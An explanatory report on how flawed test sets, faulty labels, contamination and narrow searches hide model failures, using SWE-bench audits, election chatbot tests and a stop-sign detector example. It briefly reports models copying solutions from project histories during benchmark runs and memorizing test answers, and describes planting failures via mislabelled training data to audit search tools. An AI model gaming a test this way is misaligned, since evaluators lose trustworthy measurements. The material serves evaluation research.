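In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report from an open-source project and has to fix the code. Hidden tests decide whether the fix works, so they serve as the labels. Three engineers had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.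 In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19% of tasks unsolved. The faulty tasks could account for most of those failures, and the difference between two leading models might have had little to do with their ability to write code.

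OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, while human engineers found them in 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set that found faults in 15% to 24% of tasks, but it counted only tasks that a model couldn't solve as written. OpenAI also counted tests that were too lenient, which the human engineers considered the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

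If 30% of the tasks are faulty, the model with the best pass rate, 80.3%, must have passed some of them, amounting to at least 10% of all tasks. A model might pass a faulty task because the tests accept an incomplete fix, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the solution before.

Most of these audits looked for faults where models disagreed with the label, so they would miss any wrong label that every model matched. The label error rates are therefore lower bounds. Correcting only the disputed labels also tends to raise scores, because it removes undeserved failures but leaves undeserved passes in place. To estimate the true share of wrong labels, experts would have to recheck a random sample that includes cases where every model agreed with the label.

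### Why wrong labels matter more as models improve

When a model is wrong on a fifth of cases, a few bad labels barely affect its score. When it is nearly perfect, they can account for most of its apparent errors. For a task with two possible answers, let e be the model's true error rate and w the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, then

measured error = e(1 − w) + (1 − e)w

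The first term covers the model's mistakes on correctly labelled cases. The second covers correct answers marked wrong because the label is wrong. A mistake on a wrongly labelled case counts as correct, so it appears in neither term. The table shows what happens when 3% of the labels are wrong. Its last column drops the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated.

| True error | Measured error | Share of apparent errors caused by labels | Possible range of measured error |
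|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% | 11% | 17–23% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 37% | 2–8% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% | 1–5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 75% | 2–4% |

When some test labels are wrong, a developer who halves a model's error rate from 2% to 1% can see the measured rate fall only from 4.9% to 3.9%. A measured error of 4% could mean a true rate anywhere from 1% to 7%. Collecting more cases doesn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the labels, not sample size.

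The low end of the range arises when the model makes the same mistakes as the people or programs that labelled the data, which is a realistic risk if the training labels came from the same source. A model with a true error rate of 2% could then have a measured rate of 1%. The limit on undiscovered slices would also be too low, because it depends on the measured rate.

### Labels that are wrong throughout one group

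Wrong labels scattered at random raise the measured error by about the same amount in every slice where the model does well. When they cluster in one slice, they can make the model appear to fail there when it doesn't, or hide a real failure.

For example, a hospital might label its X-rays with a program that reads radiologists' reports. If the program takes "no change in the collapsed lung" to mean that there is no collapsed lung, every X-ray with that phrase in its report gets the wrong label. A detector that finds 95% of these collapsed lungs will have a measured accuracy of 5% on them, and a slice discovery tool will wrongly report a failure. A detector trained on the program's labels may learn to classify these X-rays as clear. If it does so 95% of the time, its measured accuracy on them will be 95%, and neither a search for failing slices nor a random test set with the same labels will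 reveal that it misses nearly all of these collapsed lungs.

Partly wrong labels blur the slice instead. If a share w of a slice's labels are wrong, and a model's true accuracy on the slice is a, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w

When 30% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 68%, and one with a true accuracy of 60% scores 54%. The gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 14, and the better model appears to have a failure slice too. When 50% of the labels are wrong, every model scores 50%. These figures assume two possible answers and model mistakes that are unrelated to the label mistakes.

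People can catch this kind of fault fairly easily by looking at the cases, since the flagged X-rays would obviously show collapsed lungs. But they will look only if a tool or a poor score draws attention to the slice, and a model that has learned the faulty labels makes hardly any apparent errors.

### When the scoring leaves out the hardest cases

Correct labels don't help if the scoring ignores some of them. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) give a clear example in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*. High-magnification scans of tissue slides sometimes contain blurred areas, folded tissue, air bubbles or pen marks. The team rebuilt a published detector for these defects and tested it on the 24 slides from the original study.

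A detector also has to ignore the empty glass around the tissue, or false alarms on the background will dominate the results. The published description didn't explain how to do this. Moutselos and Maglogiannis used a simple rule that counts an area as tissue if it is colourful enough or dark enough. But blur makes tissue both paler and brighter, so the rule classified much of the blurred tissue as glass. It excluded 41.4% of the area that annotators had marked as out of focus, but only 2.6% of the area marked as air bubbles.

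The scoring didn't count the excluded areas as misses. On the remaining 58.6% of the blurred area, the detector's sensitivity (the share of the blur it found) was 0.892. On the whole blurred area, the same predictions had a sensitivity of 0.527. A reader who saw only the first figure would think the detector missed about a tenth of the blur, when it missed nearly half.

Changing the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because the rule relies on properties that blur alters. Moutselos and Maglogiannis recommend checking, before measuring anything, which image property each filter uses and whether the fault under study affects it. A similar check would reveal the problem when a hospital discards "poor-quality" X-rays before testing its detector. If patients who can't sit up tend to have worse images, discarding those images removes many of the patients the hospital should worry about from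 the test set.

The study also shows how little evidence a large test set can contain. The slides have many millions of pixels, but four of the 24 carry 70% of the marked area that counts towards the score. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted slides that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the marked area on each slide. The answer is 6.2. The rebuilt detector had an overall score of 0.688 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.84.

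That is far too wide to tell which detector is best. In the original study, the study's own detector scored 0.784 and a rival called GrandQC scored 0.762. In the new tests GrandQC led by 0.755 to 0.688, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lead also depended on counting dark spots and foreign objects, which GrandQC flags but the annotators hadn't marked. When the team excluded that category, GrandQC's score fell to 0.691 and the two were practically tied.

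### Convenience samples and missing topics

Researchers often build test sets from whatever cases are easy to get. All the tasks in the original SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects, because such projects publish their bug reports, fixes and tests together. None of the 12 is a compiler or a security tool, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can work on either.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for such omissions automatically. They ran each benchmark's questions through a language model and used sparse autoencoders, like the one in AuditBench, to see which of thousands of labelled concepts the questions activated. The coverage of a concept is

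coverage = activity of the concept on the benchmark / average activity of all concepts on the benchmark

so a value of 1 means average coverage.

Across ten benchmarks for facts, maths, reasoning and ethics, a few concepts dominated. One of the best-covered concerned English Premier League football. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, appeared in none of them. These included explaining why the model needs more information, explaining its limitations, and regulatory compliance. Keeping professional boundaries in a role-play was among the least covered. In a separate analysis, MMLU had little or nothing on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis.

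For someone deploying a customer-service chatbot, these are serious gaps. A bot that never asks for missing details or can't refuse politely could do very well on all ten benchmarks. If a concept is missing from the benchmarks, they provide no evidence of whether the model handles it well or badly. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a topic the model doesn't represent. The method also compares each concept with the benchmark's average rather than with what users ask, even though heavy coverage of football would be appropriate if users talked about it all day.

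### Training on the test

A test set can lose its value once its questions and answers are public, because they can end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other language models about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 attempts per task to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option from a later version of the software, which the hidden tests required but the bug report didn't ask for. Faulty tests can therefore reward memorization, because they require details that only a model that has seen the solution would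 include.

Contamination can raise a score considerably. A model that would solve 60% of unseen tasks will score 68% if it has memorized the answers to a random fifth of the test set. Contamination can also hide a failure slice. If the model has memorized most of the test cases from a slice, a search will find few errors there, even though the model would still fail on new cases of the same kind.

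Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. To prevent this, the research group Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes every change made to the project after the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Neither measure removes what a model has already memorized. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, which is expensive but makes leaks less likely.

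### Drift after release

Even a perfect sample represents only the period when it was collected. Later, users ask about different things, correct answers change, and developers update the product.

Elections cause all of these changes at once. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) put conversations about elections or voting at 0.51% of US conversations in the company's consumer app, and predicted that the share of political and election questions would rise before the vote. Like a move to another hospital, such a shift changes the overall error rate even if the model stays the same. If a chatbot is wrong on a third of election questions and 2% of everything else, its overall error rate rises from about 2.2% to about 3.6% when election questions go from 0.5% to 5% of the total.

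Labels can also become outdated. The correct answer to "Can I still register to vote?" may change overnight, so a test set from the previous week could mark a wrong answer as correct.

### Testing a product that nobody uses

Test results can differ from what users experience even when the test set has the right questions. Developers sell access to language models through programming interfaces, which let researchers send thousands of questions automatically. But the consumer app may add instructions, web search or safeguards that the interface leaves out.

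In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the 2026 US midterm elections. According to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

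Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. According to McQue, the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. The objection was still reasonable, and repeating a random part of the test in the consumer app is a good way to answer it.

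A test for an earlier election drew the same complaint. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers who also used developer interfaces judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate, and Meta called the analysis "meaningless". States United's *AI and Elections* came closer to ordinary use by testing a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI in an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. In every condition, the tools did not consistently direct voters to the official state website. Testing several kinds of account makes sense because there is no average user, and a person whose browsing history leans towards conspiracy theories may get different answers.

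Results also depend heavily on the questions. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. This is consistent with the figure of 13.9%, since compiling a full list of races is much harder than answering one question about a deadline. Neither figure is the error rate for voters in general. A sample that treats all counties equally gives Los Angeles County, with almost ten million people, the same weight as a county with a few hundred. To get a national rate, the reporters would have to weight the results by population and by how many people ask for such a guide.

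### Sampling what users really ask

The most direct remedy is to sample real conversations. For its midterms analysis, Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations from one week. Besides the 0.51% about elections or voting, it found that about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke its election rules about 0.002%.

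These figures describe use, not accuracy, but a developer who oversamples a rare topic needs them to weight the results. Without oversampling, the developer would have to sample about 3.2 million conversations to get 320 requests for voting advice.

Estimates for rare categories are also very sensitive to labeling mistakes. If 0.01% of conversations ask for voting advice, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them. An automatic classifier that wrongly put one in 10,000 of the other conversations into this category would add about 25 more, doubling the estimate. So the labels have to be extremely accurate even when the sample is excellent.

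Privacy makes such labels harder to check. Outside researchers can't read the conversations, so they have to trust the company's sample and its categories. Removing personal details protects users, but it can also remove what a grader needs, such as the user's state when checking a voter registration deadline. User ratings, like the ones Kawano and colleagues analysed, avoid some of this grading, but a voter who receives a plausible wrong date has no reason to complain. Anthropic's percentages also cover only its consumer app, and the products its customers build on Claude may attract quite different questions.

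### Faults that search tools share

Developers often run a slice discovery tool on the same data that they use to measure accuracy. When they do, most faults in the data affect both results. A topic missing from the test set is left out of both the search and the overall score. If the model has memorised the test cases, the score is too high and the tool has too few errors to group. In the pathology study, a search restricted to the areas that the team scored would not have found the missed blur outside them.

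A single batch of wrong labels in a test set can produce both a clean report from a tool and a good score. The two results are therefore not independent evidence, though a developer might think that each confirms the other.

The overall error rate and a search for failure slices respond differently to some faults in a test set. A few dozen wrong labels scattered through 10,000 cases hardly change the score of a mediocre model, but they can fill the top of a list sorted by loss, as the mislabelled Amazon reviews did. An uneven mixture of cases distorts the overall error rate, but a search can still find a slice that is far too common or too rare in the data if the slice has enough examples.

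Auditing agents don't need a labelled dataset, but they have similar weaknesses. Their coverage depends on seed instructions, and their labels come from a judge model. If the judge classifies a certain kind of flattery as normal, it will mark every example of it as harmless. Anthropic's objection to the election test also applies to an agent that tests the bare model, without the instructions and software that surround it in real use.

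## Using error search and test sets together

Because faulty data can spoil a search and a test set alike, developers should keep the data for the two apart. A sensible order is:

1. Measure the overall error rate on a representative test set.
2. Search other data for failure slices.
3. Collect and label new cases for each suspected slice.
4. Measure the model on those cases.
5. Repair the failures that are real.
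6. Measure everything again.

Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a slice discovery tool on dashcam photographs and then suspects that its detector misses stop signs in snow. The numbers below are invented.

### Measuring first and searching elsewhere

The company starts with a random sample of the stop signs its cars will meet. It picks random stretches from a full year of recorded driving, and people mark every stop sign they see. The test set includes one photograph of each sign, taken where the car would have to start braking. The company can't use the detector to find the signs, because the sample would leave out any that the detector misses.

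The detector misses 160 of 4,000 signs, or 4.0%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. Measuring this first gives the company a baseline for judging any repair.

The company then looks for the detector's errors in 20,000 other labelled photographs. This collection doesn't have to be representative, so it can include extra photographs taken in bad weather and cases that test drivers complained about. The company leaves the 4,000 test photographs out of this search because, if developers fixed the errors they found there, the test score would improve more than the detector's performance on the road. Ideally, different people label the two collections, so that one group's misunderstanding doesn't affect both.

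After reading the tool's top ten groups, the developers have two hypotheses: the detector does worse in snow, and it does worse at dusk.

### Checking each suspicion on new photographs

Labellers now look for stop signs on roads that don't appear in the search data. They follow a written definition of snow (on the ground, in the air or on the sign) and don't know which signs the detector missed. They collect 800 snowy photographs, and the company sets half of them aside, unused, until it has finished fixing the detector.

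The detector misses 120 of the other 400, or 30%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 35%. At dusk it misses 13 of 300, or 4.3%. This is close to its overall rate, so the company drops the dusk hypothesis.

The labellers also noted whether snow covered part of the sign. It did in 100 of the 400 photographs, and the detector missed 80 of those, compared with 40 of the other 300. "In snow" was therefore too broad a description. Photographs of clean signs on snowy streets would help less than photographs of partly covered signs.

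To find out how much the failure matters, labellers mark which test photographs show snow. Snow appears in 80 of them, or 2%, and these account for 24 of the 160 misses. Fixing all 24 would lower the overall miss rate only from 4.0% to 3.4%. With 136 misses remaining, the detector could still be missing half the signs in another slice that makes up as much as 6.8% of stop signs.

Snow matters much more where it is common. In a city where 20% of stop signs appear in snow, the same detector would miss about 8.8% of all stop signs. Johnson and colleagues point out that a company can delay the release in snowy areas as well as collect more training data there. Both are expensive, so the company needs to check first that the detector really does worse in snow.

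### When a repair moves the failure

The company trains the detector on several thousand more snowy photographs and retests it on the original 4,000. The photographs have timestamps, so the company can also separate the ones taken at night.

| Test photographs | Number | Missed before repair | Missed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 80 | 24 | 6 |
| Night, no snow | 400 | 24 | 42 |
| All others | 3,520 | 112 | 112 |
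| Total | 4,000 | 160 | 160 |

The overall rate is still 4.0%, although the detector is much better in snow and much worse at night. If the company had looked only at the snowy photographs, the repair would have seemed a complete success.

Because the company ran both versions on the same photographs, it can compare them case by case. Suppose the new version misses 20 night signs that the old one found, and finds two that the old one missed. If the repair had made no difference at night, each of these 22 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least this uneven would then happen about once in 8,000 times.

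Johnson and colleagues warn that trying to improve a model's performance on one group may worsen it on others. They cite a 2022 paper by Zhiheng Li and colleagues on models that rely on several misleading cues at once. In that paper, training a model to ignore one cue could make it rely more on another. In the stop-sign example, training on photographs of snow-covered signs might make the detector rely less on the red face and more on the post and the junction, which are hard to see in the dark.

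Side effects make an undiscovered slice more harmful. The company noticed the change in nighttime misses only because it had timestamps. Without them, it would have seen misses outside snow rise from 136 to 154 among 3,920 photographs, or from 3.5% to 3.9%, and might have attributed the increase to chance. Each later repair could make the undiscovered slice worse.

The company adds night photographs to the training data and retrains the detector. It also tests the detector on photographs without stop signs, because a detector can miss fewer signs just by reporting signs more often, and a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there is also dangerous. It then repeats the error search, because the retrained detector may have failures that the old one didn't.

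For the final figures, the company opens the locked set and draws a new random sample, because the old sample influenced its choice of repair. The detector misses 32 of the 400 snowy photographs in the locked set, or 8%, and 144 of the 4,000 photographs in the new random sample, or 3.6%. The improvement in snow is clear, but the improvement in the overall rate is small enough to be due to chance.

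### Retesting language-model systems

A system built on a language model can change whenever someone edits its instructions, replaces the model or adds a tool. Running every test after every change is expensive. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which slices to test first.

In ordinary software, one failed test usually means someone has broken something. Muse and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for language models, because a new version can be better overall and still fail some cases the old one got right. They compare versions slice by slice because an overall average wouldn't show which behaviours changed.

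The researchers tested CASPER on systems that fix reported software bugs. CASPER first runs the old version of the system on every task and uses the logs to measure how the system approached it. It measures the share of files in the accepted fix that the system also edited, and how far the system jumps between stages such as exploring the code, editing it and testing the change. The system may be stuck if it stays in one stage, or working without direction if it keeps jumping back and forth.

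An evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate groupings and selects among them, then groups tasks into slices where the system behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. Slices where the system mostly succeeded are useful because a change can break something that used to work. After the change, CASPER runs a few tasks from each slice, predicts how much the risk of failure has risen, and ranks the slices.

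CASPER ranked the slices that had become worse higher than random ordering did, on every dataset and at every testing budget, but random ordering is a weak baseline. If the budget runs out before a damaged slice is tested, the damage goes unnoticed.

### Planting failures to test the search

A company can estimate how much its own search misses by planting failures in copies of its model. Published discovery rates are a poor substitute, because they come from other data and other models.

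Suppose the company wants to plant a failure on stop signs next to parked buses. It copies the training data, labels the photographs of such signs as having no stop sign, and trains a new detector on the copy. Plumb and colleagues found that wrong labels were the most reliable way to produce the failures they wanted. They also put wrong labels in the validation data, which developers use to guide training. The company then has to check, on correctly labelled photographs, that the new detector misses stop signs next to parked buses.

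Natural failures are often milder than planted ones, so the company should mislabel only some of the photographs in certain slices. It should also vary the size of the slices. The people who read the search results must not know what was planted.

Suppose the company plants 30 failures and 25 of them take effect. Its search finds 15 of the 25, a discovery rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 77%. The rate depends heavily on the size of the failure slices.

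| Photographs of the slice in the search data | Planted failures | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 |

If the company thought there was a 50% chance of another important failure, a clean report would lower that chance to 29% at the average discovery rate. For a slice with only 20 photographs, the chance would fall only to 47%. These figures may be too optimistic, since people can plant only the failures they think of.

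### Estimating what two searches both missed

Another approach, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them and release them. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for failure slices. Suppose a slice discovery tool leads a company to 12 confirmed failures in a detector for all kinds of road signs. Test drivers, working separately, find 10, and six failures are on both lists. The estimated total is

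N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found and m is the number that both found. The two searches found 16 different failures between them, so about four remain.

This estimate assumes that a failure found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones. Suppose the detector has 40 failures, and 20 of them involve signs from a country where nobody from the company has driven. The two searches could easily produce the lists above from the other 20 alone, and the company would still estimate a total of 20, half the true number, because both searches missed the failures on that country's signs.

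More generally, the estimate comes out at roughly

N · p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

Here N is the true number of failures, p₁ and p₂ are the two searches' average chances of finding a failure, and c is the covariance of those chances across failures. c is positive when both searches tend to find the same failures. In the example, p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.25 and c is 0.075, which halves the estimate. Two tools that use the same photographs and the same embedding will usually have a positive c, so a company should treat the estimate from them as closer to a minimum.

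Other mistakes push the estimate up. False alarms rarely appear on both lists, so the company has to remove them before it counts. It also has to decide whether "snow" and "winter roads" are the same failure. If it counted four matches instead of six, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 30.

### What developers do in practice

Few developers seem to work in such an orderly way. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners, each with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations. The researchers gave them a hypothetical computer-vision model and asked them to decide whether to deploy it or work on its failures.

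The practitioners followed very different procedures and had no common standard for when a model was ready. They found and corrected some problems but overlooked others, including faults in the dataset's content and brittleness, where small changes to an image cause errors. Most didn't know the research on debugging machine-learning models, and they generally didn't use the tools from it.

Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are, and practice may have changed since 2023. But the results suggest that many models reach users without any systematic search for failure slices. For such models, the lack of a search is a bigger problem than too much trust in a clean report. Balayn and colleagues call for more guidance and better tools, but not for one standard procedure, because much depends on how people will use the model.

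### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems. The amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the places and conditions of its use. Developers must also check the data for biases and gaps.

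These rules don't apply yet. The amending law of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

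Article 10 would probably not apply to the stop-sign detector. Cars belong to a group of products in Annex I that have their own safety laws, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to that group. A hospital's X-ray detector would normally have to comply with Article 10, although the European Commission can limit requirements that overlap with existing product law.

The Act doesn't specify how many cases make a test set "sufficiently representative". Technical standards could, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

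Some American rules are more specific and already in force. For one class of software that analyses medical images, US federal regulations (published online in the eCFR) require test data independent of the training data. The data must include enough cases from important groups to give a performance estimate and a confidence interval for each. Groups may be defined by other diseases, by how the hospital took the image, or by confounders (features that could distort the result). The rules for software that helps diagnose suspected cancers contain the same requirement for groups. Under such a rule, cases with a chest drain would be a good candidate for a separate result, but only once someone had realised that drains matter.

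Broader US guidance is still unfinished. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, is a non-binding draft on what developers should submit and how they should manage risk over a device's lifetime. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing the draft a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale.

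Neither Article 10 nor these American regulations let a developer submit a search tool's report of no errors in place of test data. A search could help a developer meet the European duty to look for biases and data gaps, but the test data would still have to meet separate requirements.

### What a report should state

Article 13 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), will require the instructions for a high-risk system to give its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give results for specific groups of people. These disclosures are useful, but Article 13 doesn't require developers to state how likely their search was to find a failure, and readers need that to interpret a report that lists no failures.

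A fuller report on the stop-sign detector could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall result | Missed 3.6% of 4,000 randomly sampled stop signs, margin 0.6 points |
| Data searched | 20,000 labelled photographs, with their dates, regions and sources |
| Extent of the search | Name and settings of the tool; developers read the top ten groups |
| Slices checked on new cases | Snow: 30% missed before repair, 8% after. Dusk: 4.3%, no clear difference |
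| Known discovery rate | 15 of 25 planted failures |
| Size of slice detectable | Found 9 of 9 with 400 photographs, 5 of 8 with 100, 1 of 8 with 20 |
| Errors still unexplained | 112 of the 144 misses were in neither snow nor darkness |
| Not searched | Signs held by road workers, roads outside the test regions, false alarms |

The entry for dusk belongs in the report even though the company found no failure there, because it shows that someone measured it. The last row shows that the company had not looked at signs held by road workers. Without that row, a reader could assume that the company had checked them and found nothing wrong.
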